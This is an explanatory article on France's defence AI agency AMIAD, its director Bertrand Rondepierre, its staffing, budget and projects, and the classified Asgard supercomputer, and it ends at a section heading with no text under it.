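# France's Ministerial Agency for Defence AI (AMIAD) and its director, Bertrand Rondepierre

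## The agency, its director and its place in the ministry

The Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD) is the French Armed Forces Ministry's agency for artificial intelligence. Its engineers write AI software for the armed forces and the ministry's offices, adapt software from outside companies, and deploy the software on the ministry's systems. The agency opened on 1 May 2024 and reports directly to the minister. It works mainly from Bruz, near Rennes in Brittany, and has a research group at Palaiseau, south of Paris. Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer who came from Google DeepMind, has led it from the start.

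Rondepierre defends the agency by arguing that a ministry that wants good AI has to employ people who can build it, that France should control the AI its forces depend on, and that commanders must be able to answer for what an autonomous system does. AMIAD's ability to act on these views depends on its powers, which are narrower than the ministry's publicity suggests.

### How the ministry set it up

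The ministry was working on AI before 2024. Vie publique's *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* lists among its references a September 2019 task force report on AI for defence. When Rondepierre arrived in early 2024, about 400 uses for AI had already been identified across the ministry. He told the National Assembly's defence committee on 29 January 2025 that the ministry by then needed to get the technology into the field faster, and that it created AMIAD to do this. The record of the hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025), also includes his explanation of how he understands the job.

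The ministry set up the agency in less than four months. A ministerial instruction of 18 January 2024 set out the AI strategy. The ministry hired Rondepierre on 1 February, five weeks before it announced the agency publicly. Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, made the announcement on 8 March at a parade at the École polytechnique, the military-run engineering school at Palaiseau. Decree 2024-376 of 23 April legally created the agency and defined its missions, and took effect on 1 May.

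In his speech *Ordre du jour*, Lecornu (2024) compared AMIAD to the atomic energy commission that Charles de Gaulle created in 1945, which began France's work towards a nuclear deterrent. He said AMIAD would let France master AI for itself and so avoid depending on other powers.

The comparison makes the ambition clear, but it has limits. De Gaulle's commission was a separate public body with its own legal personality and financial autonomy, and AMIAD has neither. The technologies also differ. Rondepierre told the deputies that anyone with a computer and some published knowledge can run powerful algorithms, whereas a nuclear programme first has to master a difficult technology. Private companies also already make much of the AI that the ministry wants. Lecornu said in the same speech that the agency would meet some needs alone but would have to meet others jointly with industry.

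### Legal form and sites

AMIAD is legally a *service à compétence nationale*, a "service with a national remit". French governments use this form for units that do technical or productive work for the whole country, rather than for the central directorates that prepare policy or the local branches that apply it. Such a service is part of the state and has no legal personality of its own, so its contracts are the state's.

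AMIAD's form and its attachment to the minister mostly give it access to senior officials. Under the Ministère des Armées' *Instruction relative à l’organisation et au fonctionnement de l’agence ministérielle pour l’intelligence* (2024), which Rondepierre signed that September, he reports to an executive committee that the minister chairs and that defines the ministry's AI strategy. Its other permanent members are the chief of the defence staff, the secretary general for administration, the director general for digital affairs and the head of the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), the ministry's procurement and weapons-engineering directorate. Most of the officials who could hold up an AI project are therefore present when the minister hears about it.

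The director signs defence contracts, manages the agency's budget line and can create or close most of its internal units on his own authority. As the ministry's technical authority on defence AI, he issues formal technical opinions, and his engineers can certify AI products.

Although the minister placed AMIAD outside the DGA's chain of command, the agency relies heavily on the DGA for its daily operations. AMIAD manages its staff through the DGA, which is their employer. The DGA also carries out some of the agency's recruitment and purchasing, and AMIAD's main site is at a DGA centre, DGA Maîtrise de l'information in Bruz. Using a site that already had secure infrastructure was probably the quickest way to open in 2024, but relying on the DGA also makes it harder for AMIAD to risk a dispute with it.

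The director, the administration and the engineers work in Bruz: AI specialists in four departments, software developers, data engineers, security experts and project managers. The ministry has since inaugurated a new building for them there, according to *Intelligence artificielle : l’IA de défense désignée comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, published by the AASSDN, an association of former members of the French intelligence services that republishes ministry texts. Rondepierre thinks being in Brittany helps with recruiting because the region already has a cluster of cyber and electronics work. A small third office at Balard, the ministry's headquarters in Paris, supports the staff who follow technology trends and deal with the rest of the ministry.

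The Palaiseau group, on the campus of the École polytechnique, does more fundamental research and publishes where security allows. AMIAD's *Journée IA et Défense* (2024), a set of slides for a conference in La Rochelle, lists the group's first four doctoral projects: detecting coordinated influence campaigns, spotting faked images from their noise patterns, automatically captioning synthetic training data, and reinforcement learning for exploration, in which a machine learns by trial and error how to find its way around. According to the slides, the group is also meant to bring in young researchers who may later move to the engineering side or to the forces. In February 2026 AMIAD added a joint laboratory for robotics and drones with ENSTA, another engineering school, according to Theatrum Belli's *Création d’un laboratoire dédié à l’IA et de la robotique*.

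### The director

Rondepierre studied at the École polytechnique and began his career at the DGA, where in 2015 he conceived Artemis IA, the ministry's data-processing programme. He then contributed to the defence part of the 2018 report on AI by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. The report became the basis of France's national AI strategy. Rondepierre told the deputies that before the report, companies he approached after his training in AI would say the subject wasn't important.

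He left for Google. According to AASSDN's *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense* (2026), a ministry profile that the association republished, he held management posts at Google Research and then Google Brain, two of the company's research divisions, where he ran generative AI projects and took part in Brain's merger with DeepMind. He therefore knows the procurement system from the inside and has seen how a leading AI company organises its engineers. Much of what he says about AMIAD amounts to a wish to bring that company's way of working into the procurement system.

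Rondepierre was still head of the agency on 22 October 2026, according to La Lettre's *Paris wins London and Berlin's backing for NATO AI centre in Brittany* (2026). The article credited him and General Cyril Carcy, France's military representative to NATO, with winning British, German and Italian support for an international defence AI centre in Rennes.

The ministry announced that centre on 12 November 2026 and plans to open it in summer 2027. It is easy to confuse with AMIAD because the two will be neighbours with similar names. The new centre's staff of at least 34, including 17 French members, will work on shared methods for testing military AI and making it usable between allies, while AMIAD continues to build and deploy systems for French forces, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026). The new centre will not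 build AI itself. France first conceived it as a NATO centre of excellence, but NATO has frozen the creation of such centres, so France is going ahead without accreditation and hopes to obtain it later. Six allies have shown interest, but none has formally committed.

### What AMIAD is for

According to AMIAD's 2024 slides, its mission is to help transform the armed forces and the ministry's other branches by speeding up the use of AI in operations and administration. This is meant to give the forces an advantage in combat and help the ministry's staff work better day to day. The slides also summarize the mission as "Mettre l'IA en production" ("put AI into production").

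In software engineering, a program is in "production" when people rely on it for real work, on real data, and somebody is responsible for fixing it when it breaks. Getting a program from a successful demonstration to production is often the larger part of the job. For a military system, it requires access to classified data, security approval, suitable hardware, training for the users and years of maintenance. The emphasis on production reflects the ministry's judgment that too few of its hundreds of ideas for AI were reaching the people who could use them.

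Rondepierre sorts the uses into three classes:

- **Administrative AI** (*IA organique*) serves the ministry as an organisation like any other, with staff, accounts and paperwork. Thierry (2026), in *Un véritable changement de paradigme*, gives the drafting of arms contracts with models from Mistral AI, the French AI company, as an example.
- **Deliberate-time AI** (*IA en temps réfléchi*) supports intelligence, planning and the conduct of operations, where people have some time to think before they act. The planning of naval missions, another of Thierry's examples, belongs here.
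- **Embedded AI** (*IA embarquée*) runs inside equipment and has to respond in real time, as in missiles and avionics. The army has shown an anti-drone gun that helps its operator to aim.

Lecornu had made much the same distinctions in his March 2024 speech, so the scheme reflects the ministry's views as much as those of its author. The scheme is useful because the classes need different safeguards. An official can read a draft contract twice before signing it. A staff officer can compare a proposed plan with other information, if the operation leaves time. Nobody can review each correction a missile makes in flight, so the checks have to happen before launch, during design and testing.

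The classes also differ in how many other organisations AMIAD has to work with. A chatbot that AMIAD delivered for the ministry's staff in 2024 runs on the ministry's own computers. Rondepierre told the committee that putting an algorithm into a submarine or an aircraft requires cooperation between the newer AI companies, the large contractors that hold the design of the whole machine, and the state.

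### Who decides what

According to the ministry's presentation of AMIAD, republished by AASSDN, the agency supervises and coordinates every defence AI project in the ministry. A budget opinion from the Assemblée nationale similarly describes the agency as meant to steer the ministry's AI policy, but Rondepierre gave the deputies a more modest account of its role.

Rondepierre called the armed forces his final customers. AMIAD may choose what to build, but in practice it gathers requests from the forces, the DGA and the administration and combines them into a joint plan. It handles problems that concern the whole ministry, such as infrastructure and security approvals, as well as cases too difficult for one service to solve alone. The services remain free to build their own tools on their own data, and AMIAD coordinates their work without commanding them. Under the 2024 instruction, one of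 its deputy directors convenes the services every three months and maintains a map of who is doing what in AI.

The clearest limit on AMIAD's role is in weapons. The ministry chose not to give the agency all the AI money in its 2024–2030 budget plan, and many programmes stayed with the DGA under their usual managers. When Frank Giletti, a deputy from the Rassemblement National, asked about the planned autonomous combat drone, Rondepierre replied that it was one of the programmes he did not run and that he sometimes met reluctance.

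AMIAD is outside the weapons programmes, and its software is of little use if a contractor's system cannot accept it. Only the buyer can require contractors to make their systems compatible, and for most large systems the buyer is the DGA. In November 2026 the DGA was reviewing its contract clauses to oblige suppliers to deliver open systems that can take in AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). For embedded AI, that review may matter more than anything AMIAD can do by itself. It also suggests that existing contracts were still an obstacle two and a half years after the agency opened.

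AMIAD builds tools but does not run operations. The military cyber command, for instance, uses its tools to detect influence campaigns. Rondepierre said the agency advises on the ministry's ethics rules and on international limits on autonomous weapons, but does not write the rules, for which there is a separate ethics committee, or negotiate the limits. This division is clear on paper, but AMIAD also builds AI systems, and the ministry will often depend on its engineers to learn what a system can really do.

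### The digital commissariat

AMIAD's direct reporting line to the minister may change. In January 2025 the ministry was planning a Commissariat au numérique de défense to bring its scattered digital services into a single organisation. Anne Le Hénanff, a deputy who had reported on defence spending, asked Rondepierre what would become of his agency. She favoured fewer organisational layers in general but worried that this reform might add one and that AMIAD would lose autonomy.

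Rondepierre answered that AMIAD would join once it had grown to its planned size, and that thinking about a possible convergence could begin from the end of 2026. He still expected to remain attached to the minister. He also saw a benefit in joining, because his staff were spending effort on hosting, computing and networks and could concentrate on AI if the commissariat supplied those reliably.

The Ministère des Armées then announced in *Réforme du numérique au ministère* (2025) that the commissariat would start work on 1 September 2025 under General Erwan Rolland, absorbing the ministry's digital directorate, joint networks directorate and digital agency. AMIAD would join in 2026, the date previously set only for considering a merger.

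As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the transfer has gone through. Press reports from October and November still treat AMIAD as a distinct agency with its own head, but it could keep both its name and its director inside a larger body. The effect of the merger would depend on whom Rondepierre reports to. The commissariat answers directly to the minister. If Rondepierre keeps his own access to the minister's executive committee, the merger would mostly relieve him of running computers. If he has to go through the commissioner, AMIAD would lose the political backing that he told the deputies was a condition of its work.

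## Building AI inside the ministry: staff, money and projects

For several decades the Armed Forces Ministry relied on outside contractors for its digital work. Rondepierre wants to bring those skills back in-house. He calls this "ré-internalisation" and sometimes "ré-arsenalisation", after the state arsenals where France used to build its own ships and guns. The slides in AMIAD's *Défense et IA* (2024) list both words among the agency's key ingredients.

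### The case for employing builders

Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale's defence committee in January 2025 that an organisation cannot be good at digital technology unless it employs experts who can make AI products. As evidence, he cited companies that make AI for the civilian market, including Mistral AI. Such expertise matters to a buyer because officials who have never trained a model will struggle to tell whether a supplier's accuracy figures would hold up on blurred images from a real drone, or whether the price is reasonable, and will end up relying on the supplier's word.

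He also said that the ministry's data are confidential, so a company cannot simply take them away and train a model on them. The state will not entrust certain uses to anyone else, and his extreme example is nuclear deterrence. He wants the ministry to be able to carry on alone if AI models stop being available as open source.

Secrecy is Rondepierre's strongest argument for building AI inside the ministry, but it isn't quite sufficient. France's large arms companies have long handled classified material, so the ministry could in principle clear more contractors instead of hiring engineers. Working inside the ministry doesn't give access to all its data either. Rondepierre told the deputies that the ministry still handles secrets as if they were paper documents locked in safes. Intelligence, tactical and logistics data are kept in separate silos with different classifications, and he called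 finding ways to combine them his main challenge for 2025.

A similar doubt applies to competence. A buyer needs people who can test AI, but they don't have to be the people who write it. The DGA centre that shares AMIAD's site at Bruz measures the performance of missile seekers, the sensors that guide a missile to its target, without manufacturing them. Rondepierre's case is stronger for AI than for missile seekers, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data and can change whenever somebody retrains it. A tester who has never trained a model is therefore likely to miss things. AMIAD audits the security and alignment of the outside tools it uses (alignment means, roughly, that they behave as intended), and it would probably do this worse without staff who build AI.

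AMIAD doesn't try to build everything itself. Rondepierre distinguishes three ways of working: *faire*, making a product in-house; *faire faire*, having a partner make it; and *faire avec*, making it together. He linked the third to the confidentiality of the data. In a joint project, the partner can apply its methods to the ministry's data without moving the data.

Rondepierre said he has no reason to use his own teams if a company can do the job at the right level, at the right price and within the right time. This is a sensible test, but AMIAD is judging companies against its own teams. It needs interesting work to keep its engineers, which gives it a motive to find industry too slow or too expensive. Prices are also hard to compare, because a company quotes a full price, whereas AMIAD's costs include a shared site and staff whom the DGA formally employs, and these are easy to leave out.

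AMIAD has kept the design of some AI agents in-house. The Ministère des Armées' *Lead Tech IA et cybersécurité F/H* is an advertisement for an engineer to lead this work. The agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps on their own, are meant to help supervise and secure information systems.

### Hiring 300 people

The agency started with about fifty experts from existing ministry teams, who began joining in September 2024. On 1 January 2025 it had 105 people at Bruz, and Rondepierre expected 115 within a few months. The target was 300 by the end of 2026.

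Rondepierre and the deputies spoke of 300 "experts", which slightly overstates the number. *Bertrand Rondepierre*, the Ministère des Armées' interview with the director, gives a figure of 300 people, with 75% in technical jobs, or about 225. Rondepierre also wants one person in ten to be military, or about thirty by the end of 2026.

By the time of the hearing, AMIAD had hired fifty to sixty experts in about nine months, or roughly six a month. To grow from 105 to 300 people in two years, it had to hire faster, adding about eight a month on top of replacing anyone who left.

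It is unclear whether AMIAD managed this. The last actual headcounts are from early 2025, when Rondepierre gave a figure of 105 and ActuIA's *AMIAD inaugurates its research hub and signs partnership with Mistral AI* reported "about a hundred people". Later figures are targets. The ministry profile in AASSDN's *AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense* (2026) still gives a target of 300 recruits by the end of 2026. Ministère des Armées' *Ingénieur en développement embarqué expert F/H*, an advertisement for an engineer to start that October, gives a target of more than 300 staff "by 2027", which may mean the same deadline or a short delay.

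Rondepierre said the civil service has few AI specialists, so he looks mostly to civilians from outside it. The state's digital directorate, DINUM, publishes pay scales for digital jobs that give him some flexibility on salaries. He cannot match private salaries and doesn't think he should, but he said that pay had stopped being an obstacle to hiring. The October 2026 post offered a permanent contract on the DINUM scale and the option of remote work to candidates with more than ten years' experience.

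He therefore also relies on things a company can't offer. Some of his experts went to sea on the *Forbin*, a navy frigate. He told the deputies he was amazed by how many people applied after the minister announced the agency, despite little advertising. He thought the political situation was making engineers abroad want to come home to France, or at least to Europe.

Rondepierre would like to offer long careers, but he designed the agency expecting many of its engineers to leave for large AI companies, and he sees this as healthy circulation within a French and European industry. Military staff come for two or three years. They are operational officers, not computer specialists, and are meant to go on to senior posts knowing what AI can do.

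This is a reasonable answer to a problem he can't avoid, but turnover causes delays when the work is secret. Le Hénanff (2024), in *Environnement et prospective de la politique de défense*, gives the official time limits for security vetting: 90 days for Secret clearance and 180 days for Top Secret. A new engineer without clearance may wait months for access to the data, which was a large part of the reason for hiring in-house. When an engineer leaves, the replacement may face the same wait.

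### What the money covers

Lecornu told the newspaper Les Echos on 8 March 2024 that AMIAD would get around €300 million a year. ActuIA repeats the figure without saying what period it covers. Research Professional News pointed out in *Amiad will house 300 technical and research staff* that this would take up the whole €2 billion the government had promised for defence AI between 2024 and 2030 (seven years at €300 million comes to €2.1 billion).

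AMIAD can't be receiving the full €300 million, because many of the AI programmes stayed with the DGA. The figure is probably the yearly cost of the whole AI strategy, of which AMIAD controls a part. Rondepierre didn't tell the deputies how large that part is. He also didn't explain why he gave the strategy's total as €1.8 billion when others at the hearing said €2 billion. His total may be the same promise counted over six years, since six times €300 million is €1.8 billion.

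In March 2025 the minister announced €15 million for a defence institute on the École polytechnique campus, according to the Ministère des Armées. AMIAD has its own line in the state budget, under the programme that pays for the ministry's support functions.

Several deputies asked Rondepierre whether he had enough money and staff. Bernard Chaix, from the right-wing UDR group, compared the French strategy with the $500 billion that the American president had announced for AI infrastructure. Rondepierre accepted that France does not operate on that scale. He said he had enough money and staff for his mission, and that if 300 experts could deliver in 2026 what the private sector delivers, he would already have done a good part of the job. He said more money would let him produce more, but he didn't consider funding the real problem at that stage.

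Ten months later, the deputies Rimbert, Laporte and colleagues (2025) nevertheless proposed, in *Amendement n° II-2424*, moving €10 million from defence diplomacy to AMIAD's budget line for 2026. They wanted to speed up deployment, support field trials and reduce dependence on foreign technology. The proposal is weak evidence that the agency was short of money, because the sum is small next to €300 million a year and the amendment names no project that AMIAD had to delay or drop. However, an agency head is unlikely to tell a public hearing that his minister has given him too little money.

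### Mistral AI

The partnership with Mistral AI is an example of *faire avec*. The minister announced it before the January 2025 hearing, and AMIAD and the company signed a memorandum of understanding in March, at the opening of the research group at Palaiseau.

Rondepierre described the partnership as a trade. The ministry gets the know-how of a company with French roots and an international reputation. Mistral can tell other customers that it makes products for the armed forces, which he thought they would take as a sign of seriousness. It also gains experience with satellite and hyperspectral images, which few of its clients work on. Hyperspectral imagery records many more wavelengths of light than an ordinary camera does, which can help to tell materials apart.

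By October 2026, according to Thierry, the ministry was using Mistral's technology for arms contracts, naval missions and the steering of Pendragon, a unit of military robots that AMIAD is developing. Steering robots is much riskier than paperwork or planning, because robots may act on a bad instruction before anyone notices it.

AMIAD can train models on classified data with the Asgard supercomputer, but it gets some of its most important technology from Mistral. Rondepierre says in the ministry interview that producing everything would be unrealistic and that the aim is to start by mastering existing technologies. This goal is more modest than "ré-arsenalisation" suggests and more achievable for 300 people, but it still requires engineers who understand the models well enough to adapt them and find their faults.

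Rondepierre told the deputies that he did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company, because drawing AI firms too far into defence would distract them from their main business and benefit no one. Contract drafting fits that aim better than Pendragon does, since Mistral could sell much the same thing to a bank.

### From chatbots to robots

AMIAD's other projects are at very different stages. The simplest is GenIAl, a chatbot for ministry staff that the agency delivered in 2024. Rondepierre conceded that a chatbot was not an end in itself, but he was pleased that all the ministry's directorates had worked together on it. Similar chatbots had by then been ordinary consumer products for more than a year, so the achievement was mostly organisational, though that still matters for an agency whose job is to get software into use.

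By 2024 the cyber command was also using tools to find influence campaigns. Adversaries in such campaigns can use generative AI to produce false images, videos and soundtracks faster than people can check them. Rondepierre said that detecting deepfakes was not enough and that AMIAD was also building systems that can design a response. He would not describe these systems in public, so outsiders cannot judge how well they work or what responses they propose.

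AMIAD worked with the army's technical section on the anti-drone gun, which the army showed at an exercise on the Larzac plateau in southern France. Rondepierre said the chiefs of staff seemed rather satisfied, but he gave no date for equipping units with it.

Pendragon is far more ambitious. It is to become the French army's first autonomous robotic unit, with 75 drones and ground robots that work together to reach a military objective, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants* (2026). AMIAD leads the project, although it does not lead most weapons programmes.

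The ministry put Pendragon at the centre of the minister's visit to Bruz on 19 June 2026. The programme included demonstrations of automated identification and firing, the pursuit of a flying drone, a system that detects targets by sound, and some of the ground robots. They were to take place in the agency's *volière* ("aviary"), an enclosure where engineers can experiment safely. These capabilities are useful, but getting each to work in an enclosure is much easier than getting 75 machines to work together in mud, under jamming and against an enemy trying to confuse them. Showing that the robots work also doesn't settle who would authorise them to fire. As of June 2026, the full unit was still a plan.

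Some of the research behind such machines will come from LARIAD, AMIAD's joint laboratory with ENSTA, where the agency's researchers share technology and resources with the school's computing and systems engineering unit, according to Theatrum Belli.

Work on autonomous air combat was at an earlier stage when Rondepierre described it in January 2025. It uses reinforcement learning, which he compared to the way programs learn Go by playing against a machine. A program fights simulated air battles, keeps what works, and gradually learns to fly the aircraft and operate its weapons. AMIAD was working with the air force to get access to its simulators. The agency would consider how to put the program in a real aircraft only after it succeeded in simulation.

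Rondepierre had asked French companies with demonstrators whether these could fly soon and had run into established practices, some of which he considered legitimate. Some caution is reasonable, since a simulator leaves out things that happen in real flight and a program can learn tricks that work only in the simulator. Jean-Michel Jacques, who chairs the defence committee, warned him that many officials would use the risk of personal criminal liability as an excuse not to follow him. Rondepierre would not give a date for a flight.

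### Artemis IA and the contractors' systems

Artemis IA is the hardest case for Rondepierre because it was his own idea. He wanted it to let the ministry store and process very large amounts of data. Édouard Bénard, a deputy from the left-wing GDR group, told him at the hearing that the programme, which the ministry had entrusted to Thales and Atos, still had no concrete results. Bénard asked whether this pointed to a structural difficulty with AI projects in France.

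Rondepierre admitted fault. He said the technology and the surroundings had probably not been mature enough in 2015, and that "we were probably right a little too early". He accepted that people could question the money and the speed, but said the effort had produced some results.

Artemis seems to show that a few AI experts at the start of a project do little good unless the ministry keeps such people on it for years and can change course as the technology changes. The ministry gave a fast-moving software problem to large contractors and, by Bénard's account, was still waiting for results a decade after the idea. One can read this as support for bringing skills in-house, but the ministry already had somebody who understood AI when the project began, since Rondepierre designed it. He later left for Google, as he now expects his own engineers to leave. He attributes the project's trouble to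 bad timing, which also has little to do with who writes the code. AMIAD gives the ministry a better chance of keeping experts on projects and adapting to new technology, if the agency can hold on to enough of its staff.

Even good software has to fit into machines that large contractors designed. Suppose a start-up writes a program that recognises ships in sonar recordings. To run on a submarine, the program needs sonar data in a form it can read, computing power on board and a way to show its results on the crew's screens. The submarine's contractor controls all three. If the contractor did not plan for outside software, the system needs modifying, and the contractor can charge for that work or offer its own program instead.

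Rondepierre told the deputies that systems must be designed somewhat differently to take in algorithms from smaller companies, and that the ministry and AMIAD must change what they specify and buy. He hoped to have the first concrete cases to discuss within months. Nearly two years later the DGA, under its head Patrick Pailloux, was still revising its contract clauses, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). The DGA wants to impose open architectures, in which the contractor must provide agreed connection points so that the ministry can add or replace someone else's program without rebuilding the system.

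The June 2026 procurement status, which AMIAD is responsible for implementing, should let the ministry buy AI from start-ups more quickly. Without the new clauses, the ministry could buy programs in weeks and then wait years to install them. Contractors will probably resist, since control of the connections protects their later sales, and they can fairly ask who is responsible if an added program makes a weapon fail. Clauses in new contracts also won't cover the ships and aircraft already in service, many of which will remain in use for decades. The DGA would have to renegotiate the contracts for those or pay for the changes.

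## What sovereignty means for defence AI, and the Asgard supercomputer

Rondepierre wants engineers inside the ministry partly so that France does not have to rely on suppliers it cannot control. He calls this sovereignty. In his interview with the Ministère des Armées, he defined sovereignty in AI as mastering the technologies through people who also know how to develop them. France could then do the work itself if it lost access to one of these technologies. His definition is less demanding than the sense the word often has in French politics, where it suggests French products from French factories.

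The ministry's current definition is similar. In a statement of 19 June 2026, *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, the Ministère des Armées said it must be sovereign in designing and operating its AI systems and must control the dependencies it accepts. This assumes that France will continue to depend on others for something, so the ministry has to know what it depends on and decide whether it can accept that.

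The examples Rondepierre gave deputies in January 2025 involve several kinds of control, and France can have one without another. The ability to carry on alone matters because many AI companies that publish their models for anyone to download and adapt could stop doing so. Copies the ministry had already downloaded would keep working, but they would fall behind unless somebody in France could improve them. Rondepierre admitted that the ministry still had to rely on technology foreign private companies control, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025).

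Auditing a foreign tool lowers the risk of an unpleasant surprise but does not remove it, because nobody can predict everything a model will do by inspecting its weights. Controlling secret data and computing means that France decides where the data are kept, who sees them and which machine processes them. Rondepierre sets the strictest requirement for nuclear deterrence, where he wants the state to have its own AI capability.

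### Why secret data needs a separate computer

The main purpose of Asgard, the ministry's AI supercomputer, is control over data and computing. Its name is a French acronym meaning "sovereign architecture for generating artificial intelligence for research and defence".

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. To train one, engineers feed it examples, measure how wrong its answers are and adjust the numbers slightly. They repeat this many times, using many processors in parallel. To adapt an existing model, they start with numbers somebody else has trained and continue training on a smaller set of their own examples, which usually takes far less computing power than training from scratch.

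If the navy wanted a program that recognises submarines by their sound, engineers would start with a public model. It may handle ordinary noises well, but it hasn't been trained on the navy's recordings, which are secret because an enemy could learn from them what French sonar can detect. The engineers would copy the model onto the secure machine, adapt it to most of the recordings, test it on the rest and send the finished version to the fleet. That version would also have to stay secret, because it can retain traces of the recordings and an enemy who had it could search for sounds that fool it.

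Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* points out that the ministry can't put such recordings in a public cloud. It adds that engineers want the real recordings rather than cleaned-up samples because a model has to cope with fog, clutter and rough seas. Rondepierre said that before Asgard, the ministry had no machine with significant computing power that could handle classified data. He described the new capacity as "secret" level, which is below France's Top Secret classification, so Asgard may not be cleared for the ministry's most sensitive data.

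Isolation also makes the work slower, because staff have to check and carry in every outside model and software update. It is unclear how complete the isolation is. Lecornu said in October 2024 that the machine would not be connected to a network. The ministry later said only that it would not be connected to the internet, and Army Recognition describes a classified network with no outside link. The difference matters to AMIAD because most of its engineers work at Bruz, about 300 kilometres from the machine, and without a secure link they would have to travel to use it.

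### What is public about Asgard

C4ISRNet's *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (2024) described the plan in June 2024. Lecornu said then that the ministry would share capacity with civilian users on the model of the atomic energy commission in the 1960s. When the ministry announced the contract on 24 October 2024, it mentioned only the armed forces and defence companies as users. The contract went to the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and the French telecoms operator Orange. According to the Ministère des Armées (2024), French citizens with security clearance would maintain the machine.

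The ministry inaugurated Asgard in September 2025 at Mont-Valérien, a military site in Suresnes, just west of Paris. Inside Telecom's *France's Asgard Supercomputer Sets the Tone for Future European Wars* mistakenly places it in Brittany, probably because AMIAD's main site is there.

The ministry calls Asgard the most powerful classified supercomputer for AI in Europe. Outsiders can't check this, because the contract announcement gave no processor count or speed. The claim also excludes civilian machines and military machines built for other work, such as simulating nuclear weapons. The announcement gave no price either, although Lecornu had promised deputies ten days earlier to be completely transparent about the bids once the procedure ended, subject to an official review.

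It is also hard to tell how much Asgard does today. It was originally due to be fully operational by the end of 2025. According to Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones*, a Senate report on drones treats the machine as in service since September 2025, though the senators still judged France's overall effort in military AI insufficient. But ANOCR's *Audition de la MINARM* (2025), a summary of the minister's hearing on the 2026 budget, lists the deployment of the classified supercomputer among the items for 2026, so some of the installation may have continued after the ceremony.

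### The American supplier

Two deputies objected to the choice of an American company, HPE, for a machine with "sovereign" in its name. On 6 November 2024, Hervé de Lépinau of the Rassemblement National asked the government whether it would stop entrusting French defence AI to a foreign company, and said that the Americans had always had interests, never allies. The industry minister, Marc Ferracci, replied about the finances of Atos, the French IT group, and did not answer the point about HPE, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Groupe Atos*. In a written question of April 2025, the left-wing deputy Édouard Bénard said the choice raised doubts about the coherence of France's policy of digital independence (Assemblée nationale, *Rôle de l'État dans la sécurisation d'Atos*).

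A French maker competed for the contract and lost. De Lépinau identified it as Bull, then the supercomputing subsidiary of Atos. On 14 October 2024, Lecornu told the defence committee that the ministry had received two bids that differed considerably in price, delivery time, performance and proposed team. He said one seemed abnormally low and wondered whether the other was abnormally high. That morning he had asked the ministry's inspectorate, the Contrôle général des armées, to review the whole procedure within ten to fifteen days. The ministry announced the winner ten days later without publishing the inspectors' findings, so outsiders can't judge whether Bull lost on price or on quality. Atos was restructuring its debts at the time, which may have made it look like a risky supplier.

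Lecornu bluntly defended buying American. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he said that French sovereignty in AI did not exist for the moment. He said that 90 to 95% of graphics processors (GPUs), the main chips used to train AI, came from the American company Nvidia and the rest from an American competitor, so whoever won the contract would buy from the same suppliers. He cited de Gaulle's view that France needed the bomb quickly, even if it had to buy it at first. He also complained that people confused sovereignty with security. A foreign machine can be secure if it is isolated and maintained by cleared French staff, even if France could not build another.

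Lecornu was right about the processors. Bull's own machines use American ones, including the computer on which France's atomic energy commission (CEA) simulates nuclear weapons. insideHPC's *Eviden Delivers 104 PFLOPS NVIDIA-Powered EXA1 HE Supercomputer for CEA* (2024) describes that machine, which Bull's business delivered under the Eviden brand. France therefore accepts American chips even for nuclear deterrence, where it wants the most control.

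More recent projects still rely on American chips. According to the CEA, Alice Recoque, a large European research computer that Bull is building, will use accelerators from AMD, another American company, and a processor from the European designer SiPearl. ITPro reports in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* that Bull will also use AMD chips in Lumi-AI, a €387 million European machine.

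The critics still have a point. Bull designs the structure that holds a supercomputer's processors, and a contract would have helped keep French engineers who know how to assemble and repair such machines. The government later paid to protect that knowledge by buying Bull, which the company valued at up to €404 million, according to AFP's *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm* (2026). The purchase was completed on 31 March 2026, and the economy minister called it a decisive step for technological sovereignty. The armed forces ministry had announced in October 2024 that the DGA would lead an industrial plan for future AI supercomputers, with AMIAD taking part. France will thus have a state-owned candidate to build Asgard's successor, though probably still with American chips.

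Rondepierre answered that the problem was beyond his reach. He told the deputies that Nvidia had a near-monopoly, that the ministry had to buy its processors through partners, and that the presidency and the finance ministry were handling the matter. If a French or European company offered an alternative, AMIAD would have to work out how to use it. That could take time, because engineers write and tune AI software for particular chips. He said the agency was already doing concrete work on this but gave no details.

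This is a fair answer from the head of an agency that doesn't make chips, but it leaves the ministry with a dependency it did not really choose. If the Americans stopped selling, French staff could keep running Asgard, and the secret data would stay where they are. But the ministry would have trouble getting spare parts, software updates and, above all, a replacement for the machine.

### One machine with a short life

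Lecornu expected newer machines to overtake Asgard after only two or three years, which from September 2025 means late 2027 or 2028. Rondepierre also warned the deputies that it would be obsolete within a few years and that the ministry had to plan for continuing investment. A country that buys AI processors from abroad has to go back to the same suppliers every few years, whereas one that buys a frigate may not need another for decades.

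Rondepierre also said that retraining a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, for defence would take all of "the current computer" to finish in a roughly reasonable time. He probably meant Asgard, since he went on to discuss the machine the ministry was buying, but it had not yet been delivered. He thought the capacity was enough to provide many services at first, but accepted that more machines would let his engineers try out ideas faster.

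This weakens his claim that France could carry on alone. If foreign companies stopped publishing their models, AMIAD could keep adapting the last released versions for some time. Training a competitive successor would be harder. Every team working on sonar, drones or satellite images might have to wait while that one large model used the machine, and the ministry might need to train another a year or two later. AMIAD would have the skills to continue, but to keep up it would probably need help from Mistral AI or another company with more computers.

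### Defence AI as an essential security interest

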